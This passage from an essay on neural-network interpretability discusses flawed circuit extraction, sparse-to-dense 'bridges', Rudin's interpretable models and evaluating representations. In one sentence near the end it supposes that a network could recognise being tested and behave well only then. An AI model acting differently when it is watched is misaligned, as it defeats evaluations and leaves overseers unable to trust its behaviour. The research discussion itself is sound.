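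Drori then tested sentences with two names, in which the pronoun should match the first. The search for circuits used only sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the extracted circuits almost always gave the wrong one. Those circuits were small and looked sensible, yet they didn't show how the model worked. Drori blames the search, not the sparse training, and adds that setting removed units to zero, instead of to their average as Gao and colleagues did, may have made the problem worse.

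Models already in use also need checking, and better training methods can't change them. Gao and colleagues made a start on using a readable model to explain an existing one. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model that had already been trained, with linear maps called bridges between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark.

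Finally, a good representation doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The three rules from Florida are clear, but they predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no previous offences. Rudin claims that such a model makes possible unfairness easier to detect and debate, not that it prevents unfairness. In a neural network, changing only the readout can change behaviour without changing the representation. A network could represent "someone is testing me" as a clean, separate factor and use it to behave well only during tests.

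The argument therefore fails if it means that better representations can replace explanations. Rudin's version holds where the inputs are already meaningful and a simple model is as accurate as a black box. Rudin suggests finding such cases by requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For networks that must learn their own representations, Sheppard and colleagues are right that low error is not enough and that researchers should evaluate representations separately, but that evaluation depends on explanations that have passed their own tests.
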